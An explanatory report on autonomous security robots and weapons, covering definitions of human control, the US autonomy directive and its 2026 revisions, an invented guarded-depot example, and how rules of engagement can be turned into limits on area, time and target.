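# Operational limits on autonomous robots in security missions: trust, command training and rules of engagement

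## Autonomous robots in military, police and guard work

Autonomous security robots do part of the job of a soldier, police officer or guard without a person steering every action. They include wheeled and tracked ground vehicles, four-legged "robot dogs", flying drones, sentry guns (weapons on a fixed mount that cover a gate or a stretch of fence) and automated air defences, which shoot at incoming missiles and aircraft. Many are unarmed. Armies use them to carry food and ammunition forward and to bring back the wounded, and manufacturers offer them to airports and power stations for perimeter patrols. Others carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher, and some weapons can pick a target and fire without a person approving the shot.

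Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on its function, not its appearance, as A News explained in *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). With many military drones, for example, a pilot on the ground makes every decision about force.

### Moving, identifying and firing

A robot with autonomous movement keeps its footing, avoids obstacles and follows a route on its own. The Israeli firm D-Fence has presented an unarmed guard robot of this kind, the D-DOG. According to StartupCafe's *Câinele de pază se transformă. Nu mai latră. Trage!*, the firm claims that the robot patrols by itself. When the firm's sensor fence detects an intrusion, the system can send the robot to the spot to follow the intruder and transmit pictures to the operators. D-Fence has not named a site where the robot is working, so for now this is only a product description.

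Autonomy in identification means that software labels what the sensors detect, such as a person, a truck or a drone. Following a target that a person has already marked is a different task from finding one, as Paweł Wawrzyński, a professor at the Polish research institute IDEAS, explained to the technology site Spider's Web. A tracking program looks in each new video frame for the object the operator marked and needs no exact model of it. A program that selects targets has to search the whole picture for anything that fits a pattern. The same kind of vision algorithm may do both. Germany, for example, is paying for 50,000 Ukrainian strike drones with software that tracks and hits a moving target in the last phase of flight, but the purchase does not show whether a person or the software selects the target.

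Autonomy in firing means that the machine attacks without a person approving that attack. The interceptor drones that Ukraine's defence ministry described in June 2026 come close to this. Outlook India reported that the operator selects the incoming drone and orders the interceptor to engage, and the interceptor then guides itself to the target and hits it.

A robot may move on its own, carry a weapon or select its own targets without doing all three. An air defence gun on a ship cannot move around by itself, but it may select targets and fire. A drone that steers by camera when jamming cuts its radio link moves largely on its own, but it is not an autonomous weapon if an operator still has to approve the target. A rifle mounted on a robot dog does not show that the dog's software chooses whom to shoot. An autonomous weapon also does not need sophisticated AI, since it can compare heat, speed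 or shape with a stored profile and attack whatever matches.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three common terms describe how much control a person has over a weapon. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve each engagement. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon can engage by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can approve or stop an engagement once the system is running.

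Official documents more often use two other terms. An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both definitions follow the glossary of *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense directive that sets US policy on such weapons.

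Under the glossary's definition, selecting a target can mean choosing a specific group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general type, such as every tank of a certain model. A weapon that searches an area for any tank of that model is therefore autonomous, no matter how precisely the operator described the tank. A homing missile that locks on after launch can still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are in its view when the seeker switches on. Because the category depends partly on how a crew uses the weapon, inspecting the hardware is not always enough to classify it.

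Sources differ on whether supervised weapons, which have a human on the loop, count as autonomous. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of the US Congress, equates autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop and contrasts them with supervised ones. The directive's glossary counts supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, because they too can select and engage targets without further input. The glossary's usage is safer, because a human supervisor has not chosen the target and may not have time to stop the attack. Outlook India pointed out that the loop terms are not agreed legal classes, and that how much control a person really has depends on the weapon's design, its deployment, and whether that person can step in before it engages.

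During 2026, states moved closer to a common wording for describing lethal autonomous weapons. In March the Congressional Research Service wrote that international forums had no agreed definition. A United Nations group of governmental experts already had a provisional text, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), for weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. On 4 September the group adopted by consensus a final report that characterises lethal autonomous weapons, according to its chair's remarks in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the conference gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, A News reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

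### What is in use in late 2026

Ground robots in Ukraine have gone from experimental to routine use within about a year. The defence ministry counted 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Small attack drones have made the roads near the front too dangerous for ordinary vehicles, and the vast majority of missions are simple supply runs. The rest include evacuating casualties, scouting, laying and clearing mines, and attacks. Units log each successful mission, so the total doesn't show how often missions fail. They earn points for each success, which they can spend on equipment.

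Ukraine also uses armed ground robots under remote control. Ukrainian officers claim that a single vehicle with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days in late 2025 with no soldier beside it (Kirichenko, 2026, *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*). People had to maintain and reload it every 48 hours, or about twenty times in all. The Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine in using more ground robots, though many of the American vehicles are more complicated than the cheap, expendable ones that Kyiv buys (Croxton, 2026, *Pentagon is beginning to follow Ukraine into wider use of ground robots*).

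Legged robots already do some unarmed work. Kovac (2026), in *Georgia air force base adopts robot dogs, drones to inspect airplanes*, reports that Robins Air Force Base in the US state of Georgia is adopting robot dogs and small drones to speed up the inspection of aircraft that come in for repair. Armed versions are at an earlier stage. In 2026 the Pentagon cleared the CODiAQ, a robot dog that can carry a grenade launcher or a shotgun, for operational testing. It walks and navigates by itself while one operator runs it from a handheld controller. The contract covers 14 robots, and live-fire training is planned for October, according to 24 Канал's *Від розвідки до вогню*. This clearance does not count as fielding, which the Department of Defense defines as placing a weapon in operational use, excluding tests, exercises and experiments.

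The same caution applies to a remotely fired rifle that two American companies showed on a robot dog in 2021. They also designed it to serve as a sentry gun on fixed mounts. StartupCafe reported that a soldier loads the rifle, makes it safe and fires it over a wireless link, and that the maker says it can do none of these things without the operator.

Wawrzyński judges that remote control by an operator is still the standard for flying drones, although Ukrainian investigators believe that onboard software chose the exact target in a Russian strike on a petrol station in July 2026. Official policy most readily accepts machines that select targets and fire at them when they are used for air defence. The US directive has a category for weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles, under an operator's supervision, against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers. It restricts these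 weapons to materiel targets, meaning objects and not people. Air defence commanders also control fire through a standing *weapons control status*. At "hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order; at "tight", only at aircraft they have identified as hostile; at "free", at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly.

Humanoid robots have had the most publicity, but there is the least evidence of their use. In September 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, academic studies, patents and company documents and found no evidence that China has deployed an armed humanoid with an operational unit (*From dance floor to war*, carried by The Indian Express). The robots still use a great deal of energy and are unreliable outside controlled demonstrations. Such a search cannot rule out a secret programme, but it is a useful check on the publicity footage,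 and so is the detail of the plans. In August 2025 researchers at China's National University of Defense Technology modelled an assault on a building by troops and six robots, using equipment they thought could exist in five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons, their rules of engagement or how they would deal with civilians. The state-owned arms maker Norinco advertises its humanoid, Fuxi, for sentry duty and also offers a system for operating it remotely.

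Chinese state media have also shown armed robot dogs in exercises. The pictures are evidence that the machines exist and can walk beside soldiers, but they don't show who decides to fire.

### An invented example: the depot beside the road

This example uses an invented depot that holds ammunition and spare parts in a country at war, well behind the front. A public road runs along one side of its fence. Three unarmed legged robots patrol the fence day and night. They navigate on their own, and their software labels what their cameras pick up as a person, vehicle, animal or possible weapon. A machine gun stands on a mast inside the fence, and only an operator in the guardroom can fire it. The operator sees the robots' pictures and labels on a screen, and a guard commander runs the shift. Truck drivers, farm workers and children on bicycles use the road, and occasionally somebody stops by the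 fence to change a tyre.

The robots move autonomously and have some autonomy in identification, but the gun does not fire autonomously, so there is a human in the loop. An unarmed patrol robot would not by itself come under the US directive, which excludes unarmed platforms. Yet the operator may decide to shoot because of the label "possible weapon".

A card on the operator's desk lists the depot's *rules of engagement* (ROE), the orders that state when, where, how and against whom a unit may use force. The card allows force only after a warning, and only against a person who shows hostile intent, meaning signs that he is about to attack. ROE have to stay within the law and are often stricter than the law requires. This card is stricter because the law of armed conflict would generally let the guards fire on an enemy soldier without a warning, even if he showed no hostile intent.

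Several other terms are easier to grasp at the fence than in the abstract.

| Term | Meaning | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| International humanitarian law | The law of armed conflict, with duties to tell fighters from civilians (distinction), to avoid excessive civilian harm (proportionality) and to take precautions | The guards must consider the road before they fire towards it |
| Hors de combat | Out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture, and therefore protected from attack | An intruder drops his rifle and raises his hands |
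| Commander's intent | A short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, for use when orders no longer fit events | "Keep the stores safe and the road open" |
| Fratricide | An attack by a force on its own or allied personnel | The operator fires on a returning patrol |
| Trust calibration | The match between how far a person relies on a machine and how reliable it is in the task at hand | The operator relies on the labels by day and doubts them in fog, because they are worse in fog |
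| Over-reliance | Relying on a machine where it is wrong | The operator accepts "possible weapon" for a man with a wheel brace |
| Under-use | Rejecting a machine where it is right | After many false alarms, the operator dismisses a real intruder |
| Automation bias | The tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, or to stop looking for other evidence | The operator no longer checks the fixed camera once a label appears |

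If the operator shoots the man with the wheel brace, the result is what the Department of Defense calls an *unintended engagement*, meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets. This can happen even when no equipment has broken. The directive's definition of failure includes human error, poor interaction between people and machines, jamming and decoys, as well as faulty code. Under the directive, reducing failures means bringing unintended engagements down to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission, so the gun must still be able to protect the depot.

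Fielding the depot's robots takes seven steps, in order. The guard commander and her superiors first *delegate*, deciding which tasks the robots may do alone and which stay with a person. They then *limit* those tasks by place, time and kind of target, for instance by keeping the gun's arc of fire clear of the road. Engineers *encode* the parts of the card that they can state precisely, turning them into software checks. Evaluators *test* the robots at the fence, at night and in rain, with people carrying shovels as well as people carrying rifles. The staff use the results to *calibrate* the operators' trust, matching it to how reliable each label is in each condition. They *train* the operators and commanders, including for cases where the robots are wrong. People *supervise* the robots once they go on shift. After a software update, or when roadworks bring traffic closer to the fence, the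 staff go back to testing.

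## Deciding what a robot may do and getting approval

The guard commander at the depot first lists every job in the patrol. For each one, she decides whether a person must do it, must approve the robot doing it, or need only watch and be able to stop the robot. "Guard the fence" is too broad an entry because it covers tasks with very different consequences if they go wrong. Her first draft might look like this.

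| Function | The person's part | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Walk the patrol route | Watches | A wrong turn costs little, and the operator can call the robot back |
| Label what the cameras pick up | Watches, and checks a label before acting on it | The labels are worse in fog |
| Sort the alerts on the operator's screen | Approves the sorting rule in advance | An operator may never see an alert at the bottom of the list |
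| Follow an intruder out of the gate | Approves each time | The robot would be on a public road |
| Give the warning | Acts | The card allows force only after a warning |
| Fire on a person | Acts | Nobody can undo a mistake |
| Jam an incoming drone | Approves, or watches if there is no time | The drone may arrive within seconds |

The row about sorting alerts is the easiest to forget. If the software shows the operator only its three highest-scoring alerts, it has already made some of the choices before the operator looks at the screen, even though a person still fires the gun. Staff may discover that nobody ever decided how to order the alerts only after an incident, when they ask why nobody saw a man at the east gate.

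A robot should not need approval for everything it does, because an operator who has to approve every detour around a parked lorry has less attention left for watching the fence.

The commander can choose the patrol route herself, but she doesn't have the authority to let the gun pick its own targets. In an American unit, that decision could require approval from officials near the top of the Pentagon under Directive 3000.09, which defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

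### What the American directive requires

Ashton Carter, then the deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, and the department reissued it in January 2023. The new version is 24 pages long, up from 15, and adds a flow chart and a working group to help officials through the process, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Congressional Research Service points out that US policy does not prohibit such weapons, contrary to some news reports.

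The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not specify what level is appropriate. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level can differ between weapons, between settings and even between functions of one weapon. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require manual control. A commander who has studied a stretch of desert and found only enemy vehicles there might meet the standard by releasing a weapon that chooses among them, without seeing the vehicle it hits.

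The directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and it sets out how officials may approve autonomous weapons. Officials sometimes describe it as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official claimed that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

A second rule requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. Suppose the depot had an armed drone that was allowed to search a field for a mortar team's truck for ten minutes. After ten minutes without a result, the drone would have to stop or contact the operator. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so the protection depends on how narrow the commander's limits are.

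Some autonomous weapons also need senior review before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. They examine the design and plans to check whether the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Lawyers must also have completed a preliminary review. In the second review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The three officials then need evidence that the training, controls and tests have worked, a finished legal review, and a system for detecting when conditions in the field have changed.

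The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from this review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. The depot's gun belongs here as long as an operator selects every target.
- Supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking objects during very fast or massed attacks. The gun would belong here if it shot down incoming drones by itself while an operator watched.
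- Supervised autonomous weapons that attack objects in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for instance by jamming a drone's radio.

If the staff wanted the gun to fire by itself at people climbing the fence, none of these exemptions would apply. Rubber bullets would not change this, because the exemption for non-lethal force covers only non-kinetic force against objects. An exempt weapon still needs the ordinary testing, purchasing and legal checks, and the department's purchasing guidance must require officials to record why it is exempt.

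The directive also requires a new senior review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. Commanders in the field may not use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without going through the same process. These clauses matter because a unit may be able to change a weapon's category without building anything. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole attack alone, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to engage. The operating procedure, and the system settings that enforce it, keep the Altius semi-autonomous. A record of engagements in which no operator selected a target would be a clear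 sign that a unit had used it as an autonomous weapon.

The definitions leave other cases unsettled. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which is an acceptable "specific target group" for a semi-autonomous weapon. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not specify whether the drones may now search the area for each tank. If they may, the software has to determine which tanks belonged to the original group, and the commander's choice of target is much less specific than it was at launch.

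The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress requires the department to report each waiver and, through 2029, to send its defense committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Much less information is public. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When the group asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The review may never have been needed, or it may take place in secret, so outsiders cannot tell how strict it is. Human Rights Watch considers the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

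In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published some evidence on how the Pentagon follows its softer guidance. It surveyed officials working on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's "responsible AI" principles. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects, some at an early stage and not all of them weapons, can't give a failure rate for the whole department. But the senior reviewers must verify before fielding that a system will be monitored after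 deployment, and they cannot do so if the project's own staff don't know.

### Pressure for faster approval in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year. The new version must fit a policy that calls for faster adoption of AI and requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to correct them as needed. A gun that fires by itself while an operator monitors it could meet that definition, so the memorandum does not settle whether a person must approve each attack.

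The deadline was 3 September. There appears to have been no public report of a new directive by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. The department may have missed the deadline or revised the directive without announcing it. It must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days, but telling them does not make the change public.

Reactions to the order did not divide neatly by party. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, feared that the Pentagon would rush into a new policy without thinking through the consequences. Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology would be out of date within six months. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official under President Biden, was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys.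 He still wants Congress to write the central role of human judgment into law.

The military had already changed its doctrine on choosing targets. Officials approved the revision in April without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. A new chapter describes future systems in which AI initiates the action and a person monitors it, and adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". This is a forecast, and it does not exempt any weapon from the directive. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That reply is about present systems, so both accounts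 could be accurate.

The same doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It notes that algorithms can process far more intelligence than people can, and much faster. This makes them useful, but it also means the person monitoring them can't repeat the work and has to trust much of it. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" to address this problem but doesn't provide any. It does state that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever tools they use.

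Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum of 28 September deals with approval itself. It responds to a surge of unauthorised drones over American bases. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that it requires reviewers to treat delay as an operational risk. The details that ExecutiveGov lists would change a reviewer's job considerably:

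- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.
- A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created new risk.
- Where tests point to low or manageable risk, officials will give interim or conditional approval while others complete the paperwork.
- An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

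Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the corrected version, dated 5 November, requires officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The correction also changed how legal reviews reach the department's top lawyers.

The memorandum doesn't change the rules for using counter-drone weapons. There is a good argument for the memorandum, because a base that waits months for a radio licence while drones fly overhead is also taking a risk, and nobody used to record that risk. Still, many of these weapons probably fall under the directive's exemption for supervised base defence and so skip the senior review. That leaves mostly the ordinary safety and legal reviews, which Hegseth is shortening. An official with doubts now also has to put them in writing and defend them to a task force whose job is to speed up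 the process.

The ban on repeated reviews would cause trouble at the depot. Suppose a base in empty desert has already approved an anti-drone gun. The depot has a public road along its fence, where stray rounds and falling wreckage could hit a truck. The memorandum allows a new review in such a case, but only if somebody recognises the road as a material change and says so.

More such requests are likely because the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and field unmanned systems faster. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports a target of October 2027 for the command's initial capability.

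### Proposed limits in Congress, London and Geneva

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June that would write the directive's existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would also spell out some of what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and fall back on manual control. The weapon would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the department would have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. A separate clause would forbid letting AI decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

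The draft largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of them. It repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, NOTUS notes, doesn't detail what that judgment would look like. Its requirements for supervision and intervention may prove more important, because a weapon that searches for targets beyond radio range would struggle to meet them unless the final law accepts an automatic cut-off in place of a live link. The bill would rely on the Pentagon's operational test office to check the weapons, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain.

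Britain is reportedly debating whether to make a more basic change and drop the requirement that a person choose each target. There is little public evidence of this debate. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей* mentions in a single line a Financial Times report that Britain may allow AI to choose targets in war, but does not give the terms or say who would decide. If Britain did so, a British commander could approve a type of target, an area and a period, and leave the choice of the individual vehicle to the software. In American terms, the weapon would move from semi-autonomous to autonomous. The commander would still be responsible, but her responsibility would rest on what she knew about the area beforehand instead of what an operator saw on a screen.

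International talks have not produced a rule on what autonomous robots may do. The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026. Instead, the experts in Geneva now have until 2028 to develop an instrument, which could be a treaty or only a political commitment. About 30 countries have called for a ban, but the forum works by consensus, and the United States did not support a ban as of March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. For now, each unit must follow existing international humanitarian law and its own government's policy.

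### Speed and jamming against error and loss of control

Supporters of more autonomy first point to speed. A crew facing twenty incoming missiles can't study each one, and a rule that makes them try may get them killed. The United States accepts this argument in its exemption for base and ship defence, but only for attacks on objects and with an operator watching. The argument is much weaker for the depot's gun, because a man climbing a fence moves slowly enough for the operator to look at a second camera and call out a warning.

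The second argument is that autonomous weapons could keep working where an enemy has jammed the radio link, which is the main military advantage that the Congressional Research Service describes. Often, though, the weapon only needs to fly and home in by itself, and a person can still choose the target. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, while software could keep the drones on course after they lost the signal. Jamming makes a stronger case for autonomous target selection when the target is mobile and nobody knows its position at launch, because a semi-autonomous weapon that loses its link then has to return or crash. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia has already deployed a drone, the V2U, which can reportedly find and attack a target without a link. An army that refuses to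 build such a weapon may be at a disadvantage against one that has it.

The US government has also argued that automated targeting can be more accurate and put fewer civilians at risk. People do make targeting mistakes. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. But a machine using the same data would have the same wrong label, and a group of machines could act on it many times before anybody noticed.

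Opponents object for different reasons. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that the technology is not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and his company had a dispute with the Pentagon over the issue. Good test results could in principle answer his objection, but not that of António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, who calls lethal autonomous weapons "morally repugnant" (NDTV reports both positions). Senator Gallego thinks that taking people out of the decision to kill would make it easier to go to war, and a more accurate weapon might make that problem worse.

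Loss of control is the hardest objection to reconcile with the case for using autonomous weapons under jamming. Jamming that prevents an operator from approving an attack also prevents him from calling it off. A weapon that its makers describe as supervised, with a human on the loop, has no supervision once the link fails. Whoever approves it for use under jamming has to accept in advance every attack that its limits on place, time and target would allow.

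## Turning rules of engagement into limits on place, time and target

After the guard commander has decided which jobs a robot may do, she has to set where, when and against what it may do them. A soldier ordered to protect the stores can work out these details while on guard, but a robot needs a boundary on a map, a time when its authority ends and a list of the things it may act against. The staff have to derive these limits from the depot's rules of engagement, which were written for people.

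### How commanders get their rules

Armed forces usually keep the ROE for real operations secret, so a lot of public knowledge about them comes from model rules. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) lists nearly 300 numbered rules that any country can adapt. It has none specifically for autonomous weapons, but the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2024) asked participants to read it before its ROE course.

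ROE combine law, government policy and the needs of the operation. Policy often makes them stricter than the law. For example, the law allows some civilian harm if it is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage, but a government may forbid any attack in which its officers foresee civilian harm. Commanders still need enough authority to carry out the mission and deal with the threat.

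Under the procedure that Cole and colleagues recommend, operations staff lead the drafting with help from legal and policy advisers. They break the mission into tasks, choose rules from the menu, fill in the blanks and check whether troops could do each task under the resulting rules. Some subjects are compulsory. For instance, every set of ROE needs a rule on warnings, even if it only prohibits them. If the ROE don't mention a measure, commanders must assume they have no authority to take it, except in self-defence.

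A commander who needs more authority sends a request up the chain of command, explaining why she needs each rule and what will happen without it. National authorities approve rules of engagement, or the governing body of an organisation such as the UN approves them with those authorities' agreement. In the handbook's sample exchange, a naval commander enforcing sanctions asks for one rule that would let him use force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, and another that would let him enter a neighbouring state's waters to disrupt smuggling. His superiors grant the first but refuse the second because UN diplomacy is under way.

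The commander then issues the approved rules to the force, and may tighten but never loosen them. A higher headquarters can also *retain* a rule, which means nobody may use it until a named commander activates it. Activation may cover one case, or a set period, area or mission.

Some ROE are standing directives, while others belong to the plan or order for one operation. Individual soldiers generally carry only a card with a short, plain summary of the main rules. Boddens Hosang, deputy director of legal affairs at the Dutch defence ministry, notes in *Control Through ROE in Military Operations* (2021) that the card's content differs from that of the actual ROE. A programmer who worked only from the card on the depot operator's desk would be using a summary meant for someone already trained.

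### Which rules become numbers

Many of the model rules contain a blank, marked "(SPECIFY)", which drafters must fill in for the operation. Most of the limits that a machine could follow come from what they enter there.

| Limit | Where it comes from in the Sanremo model | What the drafter adds |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Rule 30A permits attacks on declared enemy forces within an area | The boundary |
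| Distance | Rule 53A prohibits approaching certain forces too closely | The range and the forces |
| Target class | Rule 30C prohibits attacks on certain property | The kinds of property |
| Identification | Rule 31C requires a combination of means, such as thermal imaging and a friend-or-foe signal | Which means, and how many |
| Weapon | Rule 70D permits troops to carry certain weapons in an area | The weapons and the area |
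| Expiry | A commander may activate a retained rule for a set period | The start and end |
| Number of engagements | No rule | A restriction in the order that puts the rules into force |

The menu's only rules with a blank for duration concern satellites, so staff writing rules for a robot have to add an end time and a limit on the number of engagements themselves. A soldier goes off shift, hears about new orders and remembers that he has already fired twice, but a robot left switched on will keep following last night's rule. The limit on engagements matters most for a gun that fires by itself while somebody watches. Boddens Hosang notes that the operator of such a weapon can't intervene once it has fired, except by shutting it down to prevent more shots. If the gun has to stop and wait after one engagement, the operator has time to look at what it hit.

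Other rules are only partly measurable. Rule 57E permits force against specified units that enter a zone and fail to leave when warned. Software can compare a position with the edge of the zone and time how long somebody stays after a loudspeaker warning, but it can't establish whether they heard or understood it. Whether a person shows hostile intent or is trying to surrender is even harder to measure. Cole and colleagues list signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon, but caution that no checklist can settle the matter. Drafters also leave some duties out of the text. All use of force must be necessary and proportionate, but according to Boddens Hosang the ROE don't normally repeat this, so a team that converted the written rules line by line would miss it.

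The handbook's eleven-step checklist for planned attacks gives an idea of how much a person must still decide. The first two steps, checking whether the ROE or orders authorise the attack and whether the target is on a no-strike list, are close to a lookup. Later steps require a person to judge whether the target contributes effectively to enemy action, whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the current circumstances, and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. A commander can sometimes make these judgements in advance for a small area and a short time. Limits on place and time then keep the weapon within the conditions she considered. The checklist ends with a duty to keep monitoring and reassess if circumstances change, which becomes harder the longer a weapon runs alone.

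Wood (2025) similarly argues that the legal duty to distinguish fighters from civilians restricts when, where and under what limitations commanders may use autonomous weapons, but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The Lieber Institute's *Programming Systems Like Soldiers* (2022) also argues that armed forces can confine these weapons to situations where their use is lawful. This is much easier in an empty stretch of sea than beside a public road, where the people in the area keep changing.

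### Weapons control status on the ground

Weapons control status lets a commander change what air defence crews may fire at with a single word, "hold", "tight" or "free". The main difference is that crews may fire at unknown aircraft under "free" but not under "tight". A commander can also apply a status to part of the airspace. *Joint Publication 3-01*, the American doctrine for countering air and missile threats, defines weapons and missile engagement zones for air defence.

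Giving every armed robot the same three settings would be convenient, and those settings would suit the depot's defences against drones fairly well. They work in the air because there are few kinds of target and most friendly and civil aircraft carry a transponder or follow a known route. They work less well for small drones, because a farmer's crop-spraying drone may send no signal and looks much like an attacker's from below.

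These definitions fail on the ground. "Free" would let the robot fire on anyone it had not identified as friendly, which at the depot means every driver and child on the road. The law allows attacks only on fighters and on civilians taking a direct part in hostilities, so the robot may not shoot someone just because it has not identified him as friendly. "Tight" requires identifying the person as hostile. Against aircraft, a crew can do much of this from the target's track, signal and type, but at the fence identification usually depends on what the person seems about to do.

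Even "hold" needs rewriting, because it allows self-defence. The U.S. Air Force treats self-defence as inherent in all ROE and weapon control procedures, and leaves the question of whether that includes defending others to more detailed instructions. The unit has to decide beforehand whether an unmanned robot is defending itself when it fires back at somebody who shoots at it. Cole and colleagues' glossary counts the defence of property as self-defence, but their menu has separate rules for protecting property when nobody's life is in danger, and one of those rules prohibits force entirely.

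The depot could still borrow the method, a small set of words that everybody on shift has learned in advance. It would need one status for drones and another for people. The status for people would always be "hold", which for the gun would mean firing only when the operator orders it to.

### Rules for the operator or for the weapon

Boddens Hosang argues that the classic form of ROE can handle autonomous weapons, but that armed forces may eventually have to adapt it by moving from operator-oriented to weapon-specific rules. Operator-oriented rules set out when a person may use force, largely regardless of the weapon, while weapon-specific rules attach the conditions to a particular system.

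The Sanremo menu has precedents for this in its separate rules for land mines, cluster munitions and naval mines. The naval mine is the closest parallel to an autonomous weapon. An armed mine explodes when pre-set conditions occur, while a controlled mine cannot do damage until somebody activates it. Cole and colleagues give each type its own rule, with blanks for the areas and circumstances.

Suppose the depot's staff wanted the mast gun to fire at drones by itself. A weapon-specific rule might permit this gun, with its current software version, to engage drones over the depot between dusk and dawn. The guards' rifles would stay under the old rules. An engineer would have to help draft the rule, and each software update might require a new one.

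Existing weapon-specific rules govern how troops may use a weapon and with what effects, but not how to operate it. A ban on unobserved artillery fire, for example, doesn't cover how observers contact the gunners. This division is less clear for autonomous weapons. Lowering the score at which software labels a shape as a drone means the gun will fire at more birds, even though the score looks like a technical setting. Somebody has to decide whether that score belongs in the rules or in the technical manual.

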